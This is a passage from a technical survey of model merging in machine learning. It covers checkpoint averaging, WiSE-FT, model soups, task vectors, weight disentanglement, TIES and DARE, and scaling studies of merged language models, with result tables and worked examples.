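¼(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) = θ₀ − ¾g₁ − ½g₂ − ¼g₃.

The first update is in three of the four checkpoints and the last is in only one, so later updates count for less in the average, as they would under a learning rate that falls linearly. Weighting the checkpoints unequally imitates other decay curves. The match is only approximate, because with real decay the model would have had different weights when the later updates were computed.

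Tian and colleagues took a model with 16.3 billion weights, already trained on 10.2 trillion word-pieces, and trained it on another 400 billion in two separate runs, one with decay and one at a constant rate with merging. The decayed model averaged 62.67 over their benchmarks and the merged one 63.95. They report the best checkpoint for each method and tried several merging windows, so selection may account for part of the difference. A concurrent study that they discuss found that merging only matches decay. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, reached a similar result when training models to handle long texts. For a model with about half a billion weights, the average of the last four checkpoints closely matched linear decay across 25 combinations of training budgets. The unmerged checkpoints were clearly worse and fluctuated more.

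### Averaging a fine-tuned model with its base

Fine-tuning often makes a model better on the new data and worse on everything else. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, propose to average the fine-tuned model with its base, a method they call WiSE-FT:

θ = (1 − α)θ_pre + αθ_ft.

They fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it there and on five related collections, which include sketches, sculptures and pictures chosen because they had fooled an earlier classifier:

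| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on the five collections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beats both of the models it combines in both columns. Setting α to 0.5 was close to the best choice in many of the experiments, so users can get most of the benefit without any data to tune α. Choosing the best α for each column would have added only 0.3 and 0.5 points, respectively.

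To explain this, Wortsman and colleagues studied a simpler case in which they fine-tuned only the last layer, so that averaging weights is exactly the same as averaging outputs. The base and fine-tuned models made different mistakes, and each tended to be more confident on the kind of picture it was better at, so when they disagreed, the average usually agreed with the better one. Averaging can help even when the base model is poor. On satellite and wildlife photographs from new places or times, the base model was right less than 30% of the time, but averaging improved on the fine-tuned model by 3.5 and 6.2 points respectively.

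*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula to improve a model on tasks it does badly. On nine such tasks for CLIP, patching raised accuracy by 15 to 60 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Here α does need tuning, on held-out data from both the new task and a task the model should still do well. Larger models were easier to patch, and fine-tuning also changed them less. The improvement partly carried over to related material. Patching CLIP on half the categories in a collection of satellite images raised its accuracy on the other half by 7.3 points.

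Patching can also be repeated, with each patched model serving as the base for the next task. Fine-tuning the smallest CLIP model on the nine tasks in turn left its combined accuracy on old and new tasks 4.6 points below the original model's without interpolation, and 11 points above it with interpolation after each task. This matters for keeping a model current as new data arrive.

### Model soups

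Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best result and discard the others. Wortsman and colleagues average the results instead and call the product a model soup. A uniform soup contains every model in equal parts. A greedy soup leaves out the ones that do harm:

1. Measure each fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out data and sort the models from best to worst.
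2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average the next model in the list with all those already in the soup, giving each an equal weight.
4. Keep the new model if held-out accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list runs out.

On the held-out data, a greedy soup can never score below the best single model, because the procedure starts there and rejects every step down. This is how soups of 72 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet did on fresh data, again with the five related collections:

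| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on the five collections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup (5 of the 72 models) | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup gets most of the ensemble's advantage but requires running only one model. In another test, with a much larger image model, a greedy soup of 14 of 58 models scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the model that had done best on held-out data.

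Results on text were weaker. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on four classification tasks, 32 times for each combination. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations, often by very little. One gain of 0.7 points, on a test with 277 examples, was two more correct answers. Uniform soups never beat the best model and sometimes failed completely. On a test of grammatical judgement where 0 means no better than chance, uniform averaging lowered the largest T5 model's score from 61.7 to 0. The random search had included very high learning rates, and a few bad models are enough to spoil a uniform average.

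### Two identities

Model soups and task vectors are closely related. Suppose N models come from the same base, so that θᵢ = θ_pre + τᵢ for each. Their average is

(1/N) Σθᵢ = (1/N) Σ(θ_pre + τᵢ) = θ_pre + (1/N) Στᵢ.

A uniform soup is therefore the base plus the sum of the task vectors, with a coefficient of 1/N.

The second identity covers unequal weights αᵢ. Adding the weighted task vectors to the base gives

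θ_pre + Σαᵢτᵢ = θ_pre + Σαᵢ(θᵢ − θ_pre) = (1 − Σαᵢ)θ_pre + Σαᵢθᵢ.

If the weights sum to 1, the first term on the right is zero, so one can compute the edited model without the base, even if some weights are negative. For instance, an analogy with λ = 1 has weights of 1, 1 and −1, so θ_pre + τ_C + τ_B − τ_A equals θ_C + θ_B − θ_A. Extrapolating from one model past another, as in 2θ₂ − θ₁, doesn't require the base either.

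The base model's weights cancel out of the averaging formula, but every fine-tuned model still contains what the base learned in pretraining, and averaging does not remove it.

When the fine-tuned models' coefficients do not sum to 1, the base model stays in the formula. Adding eight task vectors with a coefficient of 0.4 each gives a sum of 3.2, so the base gets a coefficient of −2.2. This is extrapolation, because the new model lies outside the range spanned by the base and the eight fine-tuned models. Linear mode connectivity describes what happens between models, so it cannot by itself explain why such edits work.

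### Less noise or more knowledge?

Averaging can improve a model in two ways, the first of which is by reducing noise. When several models learn the same task from the same data, each task vector has a part that they all share and a part that depends on chance details of the run, such as the order of the examples. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged. If the chance parts are equally long and unrelated, the average of N of them is shorter than each one by a factor of √N.

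The accidental part can be large. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned networks on clip art that ended up about 157 units from their base and 178 from each other. If the accidental parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part, these distances imply that the shared part is about 94 units long and each accidental part about 126.

Wortsman and colleagues tested this kind of gain almost in isolation by averaging 20 CLIP models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy rose even though all the models had seen the same data. They also found that averaging two models helped more when the angle between their task vectors was wider, as one would expect if averaging cancels what the models do not share.

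Averaging can also combine knowledge from different datasets. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the original CLIP with six copies fine-tuned on different datasets, including food, cars, textures and CIFAR-10. They tested the result on CIFAR-100, which none of the copies had trained on and which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 6.4 points higher than the original CLIP's. However, this comparison is only with the original CLIP, and some copies helped much more than others, so the best single copy might account for a good part of the gain.

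Combining models of different tasks calls for a different coefficient than averaging models of one task. Averaging N models gives each task vector a coefficient of 1/N. If the models share a task, the part their vectors have in common stays at full strength, but if the tasks differ, each task's own vector is cut to 1/N of its length. This may be why Ilharco and colleagues got their worst patching results when they fine-tuned on nine tasks separately and then combined the models. They searched only between the base model and the average, so no task vector could have a coefficient above 1/9, or about 0.11. In the later experiments on adding task vectors, the best coefficients were often between 0.3 and 0.5.

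A soup of models from different years could benefit in both ways. One would have to compare it with a soup of the same number of models from a single year to find out how much it gains from covering several years.

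## Why does weight arithmetic work, and what does it assume?

Suppose a model's output is w₁ · w₂ · x, where x is the input and both weights start at 1. One edit adds 1 to w₁ and another adds 1 to w₂. Each edit alone raises the output from x to 2x. If their effects simply added up, both together would raise it by 2x. In fact the weights become (2, 2) and the output 4x, a rise of 3x. For edits of any size a and b,

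(1 + a)(1 + b)x = x + ax + bx + abx.

The terms ax and bx are the separate effects of the two edits, and abx is a cross term that appears only when someone makes both. Task arithmetic leaves out this cross term, which is as large as each separate effect when a and b are 1, but only a tenth as large when they are 0.1. Fine-tuning usually moves a large model's weights only a short way, so perhaps task arithmetic works because the cross terms are too small to matter.

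### The tangent-space explanation

The gradient ∇f(x; θ_pre) lists how fast the model's output f changes as each weight changes, starting from the base model. For a small task vector τ,

f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_pre).

This is the first-order, or tangent-space, approximation. The right-hand side defines a linearised model, whose output is linear in its weights but can still be a complicated function of the image or text x. A linearised model has no cross terms, so the effects of several task vectors add up exactly. The approximation is exact throughout training for infinitely wide networks, but researchers have to test it for real ones.

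Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, did so with CLIP and the eight image tasks from the original task-arithmetic experiments. They fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way, then put the resulting task vectors into a linearised copy of CLIP. If fine-tuning had stayed where the approximation holds, the linearised copy would have done as well as the real model. On single tasks it was clearly less accurate. These are the results of addition and negation for the smallest model, ViT-B/32:

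| Model | Accuracy after adding eight vectors (%) | Share of the separate models' accuracy kept (%) | Target accuracy after negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | – | 48.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| Linearised after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| Linearised before fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |

Linearising the model after training lowers accuracy by 14 points when task vectors are added, so ordinary merged models must be using the part of the network that the linear approximation leaves out. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore reject the tangent-space explanation as a full account. Yet the linearised models, though less accurate on each task, show less interference between tasks. They keep a larger share of the separate models' accuracy when merged, and they forget more of the target task when its vector is subtracted.

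This rejection may not apply to every language model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a linearised model can approximate fine-tuning well. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports that earlier work found linear behaviour in language models fine-tuned with prompts, but only when the prompts and the scale of training met specific conditions.

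A weaker kind of linearity also seems common. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, interpolated between the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base on different tasks. At each layer, the interpolated model's activations were often close to the same interpolation of the two models' activations. This goes further than linear mode connectivity, which concerns only the loss, but both cover only interpolation.

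### Weight disentanglement

Even if effects added up exactly, task vectors could still interfere. A vector for traffic signs might change the model's answers about satellite images, and adding that change exactly would not make it harmless. Merging needs each vector to act only on its own task's inputs, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. Let D_t be the set of inputs for task t, and suppose that no input belongs to two tasks. A model is weight-disentangled for a set of task vectors if, for every choice of coefficients in some range,

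f(x; θ_pre + Σ λ_s τ_s) = f(x; θ_pre + λ_t τ_t) for x in D_t,

f(x; θ_pre + Σ λ_s τ_s) = f(x; θ_pre) for x outside all the tasks.

The definition doesn't require linearity. For example, suppose a model's output is w₁³ · max(0, x) + w₂³ · max(0, −x). The output depends only on w₁ for positive inputs and only on w₂ for negative ones, so edits to the two weights never interfere, however large they are.

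Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call disentanglement the only necessary condition for task arithmetic. That is true almost by definition, because the two equations describe successful task arithmetic. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that the concept describes the desired outcome without explaining its cause. Disentanglement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a vector that changes nothing satisfies it.

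The requirement that tasks have separate inputs seriously restricts edits in time, because the same question may have different right answers in different years. If the 2016 vector makes the model answer "Who is the prime minister?" with one name and the 2020 vector makes it answer with another, no merged model can match both, so the definition cannot hold for that question.

To measure how far two vectors are from the ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compare the merged model's labels with those of a model edited with one vector only:

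ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = (share of task 1 inputs whose label changes when λ₂τ₂ is added) + (share of task 2 inputs whose label changes when λ₁τ₁ is added).

For CLIP, this disentanglement error was low near the base model and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1, which fits the finding that the best coefficients are usually below 1. Any network has zero error when both coefficients are zero, so a low error is informative only at coefficients large enough for the vectors to improve their own tasks.

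### Where disentanglement comes from

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Training ViT-B/32 on one task at a time gave an average accuracy of 48.5%, but adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. Networks trained from scratch move far from their starting weights, which could make the cross terms large, but the linearised version has no cross terms and still fell from 27.8% to 3.8%. Its vectors must have changed the network's outputs on one another's inputs, so disentanglement comes from pretraining, not from the architecture or linearity.

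The neural tangent kernel helps to explain what pretraining changes. For two inputs x and x′, it is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_pre) · ∇f(x′; θ_pre).

In a linearised model, the neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on x changes the output for x′. If the kernel is close to zero whenever x is a satellite image and x′ is a car, training on satellite images barely changes the model's outputs for cars. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues broke CLIP's kernel down into its component functions and found that those used for satellite images were much stronger on satellite images than on cars. How pretraining produces this separation is still an open question.

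Liu and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model uses different internal features for different tasks. They prove that if two tasks share no features, and the tangent-space approximation holds, the model is disentangled for those tasks. They concede that real tasks often share features, so the theorem describes an ideal case. As indirect evidence, they show that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices, each of which corresponds to a feature, are nearly at right angles to each other. This is weak support, because columns of random numbers in matrices of that size would also be within a few degrees of a right angle, and networks with random weights cannot be merged this way.

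### Fine-tuning for later arithmetic

Researchers can also train models so that their task vectors combine better. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues linearise CLIP before fine-tuning it (the last row of the table above). This recovers most of the single-task accuracy lost by linearising after fine-tuning, and it keeps the disentanglement. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy after adding task vectors by 5.1 points for ViT-B/32 and by 3.4 points for the much larger ViT-L/14. The user also has to run the merged model in its linearised form.

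Iurada and colleagues point out that linearising does not by itself confine a vector to its own task. For that, the vector for task t must also satisfy

τ_t · ∇f(x; θ_pre) = 0 for every input x of every other task.

Checking this condition directly requires the other tasks' data, which the person doing the fine-tuning may not have. The method of Iurada and colleagues, TaLoS, avoids the problem by changing only weights that hardly affect any task:

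1. Score each weight by how sensitive the base model's predictions are to it, using the average squared gradient of the log-probability on the task's data.
2. Freeze all but the least sensitive 1 to 10% of the weights.
3. Fine-tune the rest and subtract the base model as usual.

This relies on the same weights being unimportant for every task. To test that, Iurada and colleagues used one task's data to find the 10% of weights with the lowest scores, then deleted them. The models kept their accuracy on the other tasks as well. These are the results of adding task vectors, with the training cost for the largest language model they tried:

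| Fine-tuning method | ViT-B/32 accuracy (%) | ViT-L/14 accuracy (%) | T5-Large accuracy (%) | Time per training step, T5-Large (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 | 86.1 | 75.4 | 0.99 |
| Linearised | 76.7 | 88.3 | 69.4 | 1.89 |
| TaLoS | 79.7 | 88.4 | 79.1 | 0.49 |

TaLoS needs less compute than both alternatives and is at least as accurate, although for T5-Small it only equalled ordinary fine-tuning. Linearised fine-tuning helped the image models but made T5-Large six points worse, so results from CLIP may not hold for language models.

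Weights with low sensitivity can still produce cross terms when they change together. If both weights in the toy model w₁ · w₂ · x start at 0, changing either one alone does not affect the output, so both look safe to change. But adding 1 to both changes the output from 0 to x. Iurada and colleagues therefore had to test whether TaLoS models behave almost linearly, and they report that they do. Choosing less sensitive weights also involves a trade-off, because weights with no influence at all could not learn the task.

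Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, share a summary of each task's data instead of the data. In a linearised model, the average squared change that vector τ_s causes in the outputs for task t is

λ_s² · τ_sᵀ G_t τ_s,

where G_t is a matrix computed from the base model's gradients on task t. Anyone who has G_t can penalise this interference during training without seeing a single example. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store, so they approximate it layer by layer with products of small matrices. They report that the resulting vectors work about equally well over a range of coefficients, which would remove the need for data to tune λ.

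Simpler restrictions also help. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) trains only the parts of the network that pass information between positions in the input, which also contain most of the weights TaLoS selects. Liu and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/32 and got 78.1% accuracy after addition, compared with 70.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Their own method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update towards right angles to each other. It raised the merged ViT-L/14's accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%, and they highlight that the merged model then matched its separate models almost exactly. But the separate models' average accuracy seems to have fallen from roughly 94% to 88%, judging by the merged accuracy divided by the share of the separate models' accuracy that it kept. Merging did improve by four points, but the near-perfect match is partly due to the separate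 models being less accurate.

### Related and conflicting tasks

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves results without the tangent-space approximation, but for a very small model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The tasks are yes-or-no questions whose answer depends on which of two opposing kinds of token is more common in the input.

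They consider the model θ_pre + τ₁ + λτ₂ and a number ρ for the correlation between the tasks. It is positive if learning one task helps with the other (aligned tasks), zero if the tasks are unrelated, and negative if learning one harms the other (contradictory tasks). The merged model provably does both tasks if they are unrelated or aligned and

λ ≥ 1 − ρ + β,

where β is a small constant. The more the tasks have in common, the less of the second vector the model needs. To forget the second task and keep the first, any λ ≤ 0 is enough if the tasks are unrelated. If they are contradictory, λ has to lie between about −1/ρ² and 1/ρ, up to constant factors. Both limits are negative because ρ is.

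Li and colleagues also tried this on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, which the model had to classify as odd or even. By changing how colour went with the answer, they made pairs of tasks of each kind:

| Relation between the tasks | Best λ for doing both | Accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 (%) | Best λ for forgetting task 2 | Accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.4 | 91.8 and 88.4 | −0.6 | 95.0 and 50.3 |
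| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.6 and 92.5 | 0 | 95.2 and 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.5 and 62.5 | −1.0 | 94.2 and 5.0 |

As the theory predicts, aligned tasks are easy to combine and hard to separate, while contradictory tasks are hard to combine and easy to separate. But the exact thresholds apply only to the toy model. Its condition for addition sets no upper limit on λ, whereas too large a coefficient damages real models.

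Another theorem covers weighted sums of task vectors, similar to those used in analogies. If at least one of several unrelated tasks correlates with a new task, some weighted sum of their vectors works on the new task. The right coefficients depend on those correlations. In a test with two tasks involving digits, the best combination, 1.2τ₁ − 0.6τ₂, scored 91.7% on a third task, compared with 88.1% for the better of the two fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues found this combination by trying 676 of them on the third task. Someone without data from the new task would need another way to learn the correlations.

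Text from different years mixes these categories. News from two different years is aligned in most respects, because the language barely changes, but contradictory about every fact that has changed, so a single correlation for the whole task cannot describe it.

### Task vectors as gradients

Training itself offers another explanation. Suppose that each fine-tuning run consists of one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, with learning rate η. If g_t is the gradient of task t's loss at the base model, then τ_t = −ηg_t, and adding the vectors gives

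θ_pre + λ Σ τ_t = θ_pre − λη Σ g_t.

The right-hand side is also what one step of training on all the tasks together would produce with a learning rate of λη, so in this case task arithmetic is equivalent to joint training. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) proves this and works out what happens after more steps. Each separate run then computes its next gradient at its own new weights, while joint training computes it at shared weights. Apart from smaller terms, the resulting gap is proportional to η² and to the curvature of the losses. The cross term in the toy model also comes from curvature.

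The exact result covers a single step, but real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands, each on a small batch of data and often with a more elaborate optimiser than plain gradient descent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover this. Their bound on the gap also applies only to simple feed-forward networks, not transformers. The evidence for real models therefore comes from experiments on seven image tasks. Gradients from the first five epochs pointed in much the same direction as the first (cosine similarity above 0.8), and merging models after one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones, in line with what Ilharco and colleagues had found for short runs.

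Under this account, negation subtracts −ηg_t from the base, which is a small step of gradient ascent. This is consistent with Ilharco and colleagues' finding that gradient ascent did at least as well as negation once they scaled it down.

### Adding log-probabilities

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, combine the outputs of language models instead of their weights. If p_b is the base model's probability for the next token and p_i that of specialist i, the combined probability p̂ satisfies

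log p̂ = log p_b + Σ (log p_i − log p_b) + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the same form as adding task vectors to a base. They prove that the combination is correct if at most one specialist differs from the base at any point in the text. For example, suppose that one model copies text but changes every A to B, and another changes every C to D. At an A, the second model agrees with the base, so its term is zero and the first model decides.

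Kumar and colleagues show that adding weights is equivalent to adding outputs for linear maps. For deep networks, they offer only an analogy with weight disentanglement. But to the extent that the tangent-space approximation holds for a deep network, adding task vectors also adds the changes they each make to its raw output scores.

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by combining a mathematics specialist with a programming specialist. The combination solved 30.5% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 24.4% for the programming specialist alone. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, it scored 41.2%, compared with 50.2% for the mathematics specialist. Adding outputs involves no cross terms between weights, so such terms cannot have caused this nine-point drop. Some interference must arise because the specialists disagree about the same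 token. Combining more than two specialists sharply degraded the text. Kumar and colleagues did not compare their method with merging weights.

### Task arithmetic as a restriction

Choosing coefficients for nine task vectors means searching a space of nine dimensions, out of the many millions in which the weights could move. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, treat this as implicit regularisation, a built-in limit on how closely the merged model can fit the data used to tune it. They asked whether the limit helps. Using a tenth of the original training data, they either tuned the coefficients or trained all the weights, starting from the merged model. (For language models, they trained LoRA updates.)

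Training the weights consistently worked best on nine image tasks and four language tasks. For ViT-B/32, it raised the accuracy of the untuned merged model by 17.7 points. When Yang and colleagues kept only the part of the weight change that lay within the space of the task vectors, the gain disappeared. On the image tasks, even training the base model on the same data beat plain task arithmetic, TIES and DARE with tuned coefficients, though training a merged model worked better still.

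Some combinations of task vectors give good multi-task models, but better models usually lie outside these combinations. Finding them requires training the weights, which takes the extra computing that weight arithmetic is meant to avoid. Staying within the combinations helps when data are very scarce. In a test with two tasks and 53 classes, tuning the coefficient did better than training the weights when there were extremely few examples, because tuning only a coefficient leaves little room to overfit.

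## Why do merged models interfere, and how far can this be repaired?

Most researchers studying interference look for repairs that take less compute than training the merged model further. These repairs change the task vectors before combining them or weight them differently.

### How task vectors disturb one another

Fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights, but many of the changes do very little. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) kept only the largest 20% of the changes in each of eleven task vectors and set the rest to zero, and the models did about as well as before. The small changes still count in an average, though. If fine-tuning raises a weight by 0.6 in one model and barely changes it in two others, the average raises it by only about 0.2.

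Models can also change the same weight in opposite directions, so that their changes cancel when merged. Yadav and colleagues found such conflicts even between two models after discarding the small changes, and found more conflicts as they merged more models. Reversing the signs of the large changes badly damaged the models, while reversing the signs of the smallest 70 or 80% had little effect.

Task vectors can interfere even when they change different weights. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Task A's update adds 1 to the weight from the first input to the first output, and task B's adds 1 to the weight from the first input to the second output. No signs conflict, and the cosine similarity of the updates is 0. But both updates act on the first input, so whenever task B's data activate it, task A's update also changes the layer's output, which violates weight disentanglement.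 In a large matrix, the inputs that an update acts on form a subspace, and two updates interfere when their subspaces overlap. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent methods that work on these subspaces directly.

### Trimming and dropping changes

TIES, the method of Yadav and colleagues, deals with small changes and opposite signs in three steps:

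1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes (typically the top 20%) and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes across all the vectors. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. For each weight, average only the nonzero changes that have the elected sign.

The user then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base model. Here is an example with three task vectors and four weights, in which the trimming step keeps the largest two changes in each vector:

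| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Task vector B | 0.03 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Task vector C | −0.06 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Plain average | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Plain sum | 0.57 | 1.23 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| TIES | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

For weight 3, the upward changes total 0.60 and the downward ones 0.30, so TIES averages the upward changes from A and C. Task B loses its downward change to this weight and gets an upward one instead. Scaling the plain sum can't give the same result, because a coefficient that suits weight 1 makes the change to weight 2 about twice as large as it is in TIES.

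With λ tuned on held-out data, TIES beat plain task arithmetic by 0.7 to 3.6 points on two T5 and two CLIP models, but the merged models were still 8 to 17 points less accurate than the separate fine-tuned ones. Leaving out any one of the three steps lowered T5-Base's accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Leaving λ at 1 lowered it by 2.5, so the choice of coefficient mattered more than any single step.

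The way TIES elects signs could be improved. In an experiment that merged small sets of added weights, TIES scored 66.4%. When Yadav and colleagues instead took the signs from a model trained on all the tasks together, the score rose to 72.0%, close to that model's own 73.1%. This is impractical as a fix, because anyone who has the jointly trained model can use it instead of merging.

DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) propose in *Language Models are Super Mario*, removes changes at random. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, task vector A might become (1.20, 0, 0, −0.06). The expected value of a change x stays the same:

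p · 0 + (1 − p) · x/(1 − p) = x.

A layer's output is a sum over thousands of weights, so the random errors should largely cancel. When each change is dropped with probability p = 0.9, two vectors both keep a change at only 1% of the weights, so they rarely conflict.

With DARE, Yu and colleagues could drop 99% of the fine-tuning changes in a 70-billion-weight mathematics model, but not in its 7- and 13-billion versions. DARE helped less with merging. Adding it to five methods changed the average scores of two small language models by between −0.03 and 0.84 points, and results for larger models were mixed.

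Rescaling also adds noise. If DARE drops a change of size x with probability p, the variance of the rescaled change is x²p/(1 − p), or 9x² when p is 0.9, so the method depends on the changes being small. Most changes in the fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested were below 0.002. They then compared Llama 2 with a coding model built on Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens. The changes were often above 0.01, and dropping a tenth of them cut the coding model's score on a programming test from 63.4% to 0. DARE may therefore fail on a model updated by long training on new text.

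### Using data to weight the models

TIES and DARE need data only to tune their settings. Yadav and colleagues tested TIES with fixed settings and no data. It beat task arithmetic with a fixed λ on three of the four models but did 3.5 points worse on T5-Base.

Fisher merging uses data to decide how much each model should count for each weight. *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021) sets every weight to

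θ = Σ F_t θ_t / Σ F_t,

where F_t is the weight's Fisher information for task t, the average squared gradient that TaLoS also uses to find unimportant weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one model with F = 9 and 0.6 in another with F = 1, the merged value is 0.24. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the Bayesian reasoning behind this. Each fine-tuned model stands for a bell curve of plausible values for each weight, narrow where the Fisher information is high, and the merged model is the most probable point under all the curves together.

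The method needs example inputs from every task but no labels, because it uses the model's own predictions instead. In the TIES experiments, it did worse than tuned task arithmetic on all four models.

*AdaMerging* (2023) learns the coefficients, either one per task or one per task in each layer. It needs unlabelled test inputs from all the tasks, and adjusts the coefficients to lower the entropy of the merged model's predictions, which makes the model more confident. Low entropy is a reasonable substitute for accuracy, since entropy and loss had a correlation of 0.87 across eight tasks. However, a model can be confident and wrong, for instance about a fact that has changed since its training.

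### Larger models and more specialists

Most early merging experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged two to eight specialists (models fine-tuned for one kind of task) made from Google's PaLM-2, in sizes from 1 to 64 billion weights. Larger models were easier to merge, and so were models whose base had first been trained to follow instructions (instruction-tuned). Without instruction tuning, merged models with 8 billion weights kept 66% of the specialists' performance when there were two specialists and only 39% when there were eight. With it, they kept 91% and 86%. For the largest instruction-tuned models, averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE all gave similar results.

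Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, extended this to 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They trained specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and programming, and found that the average loss of a merged model follows

L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b),

where N is the size of the model, k the number of specialists, and b a small constant. The second term shrinks because averaging k task vectors divides their variance by k. Five specialists gave 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six gave 90%. The choice of method made little difference by then. With eight specialists at 32 billion weights, the four methods were within about 2% of one another.

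In the TIES experiments, by contrast, every method got worse as Yadav and colleagues added tasks. But these experiments compare the merged model with a specialist on each merged task, whereas Wang and colleagues mainly report loss over all nine areas, including those whose specialists are not in the merge. A merged model can cover more areas while falling further behind each specialist. As k grows, the merged model approaches the base plus the average of all the task vectors. The loss of that model is L∞, which may be well above a specialist's loss in its own area.

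The formula also describes an average over many possible groups of specialists, so any particular group may still merge poorly. It applies to loss, whereas benchmark scores were noisier and often stopped improving sooner.

Developers already use merging in released models. Lee and colleagues cite Command A, Cohere's 2025 language model for businesses, as an example. Yadav and colleagues (2024) report that the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 combined checkpoints from different versions of the data, different settings or different stages of training. Merging such checkpoints is closer to making a model soup than to combining unrelated skills, and is probably easier.

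### Tasks that fail under every method

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, looked for combinations that no method can merge. They fine-tuned eight base models, from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families, on eight GLUE tasks each. For each base, they merged the eight specialists in five ways: averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE, and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy in %):

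| Task | Specialist | Average | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| MRPC (do two news sentences match?) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| QQP (do two questions match?) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

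Scores on SST-2 and RTE stay high under every method except DARE, while scores on QQP and WNLI are poor under all of them. The identical scores on QQP suggest that the merged models gave the same answer to every pair of questions. WNLI has only 71 yes-or-no items, but scores around 20% are still far below chance, so the models must have systematically reversed the answers or often given no valid answer.

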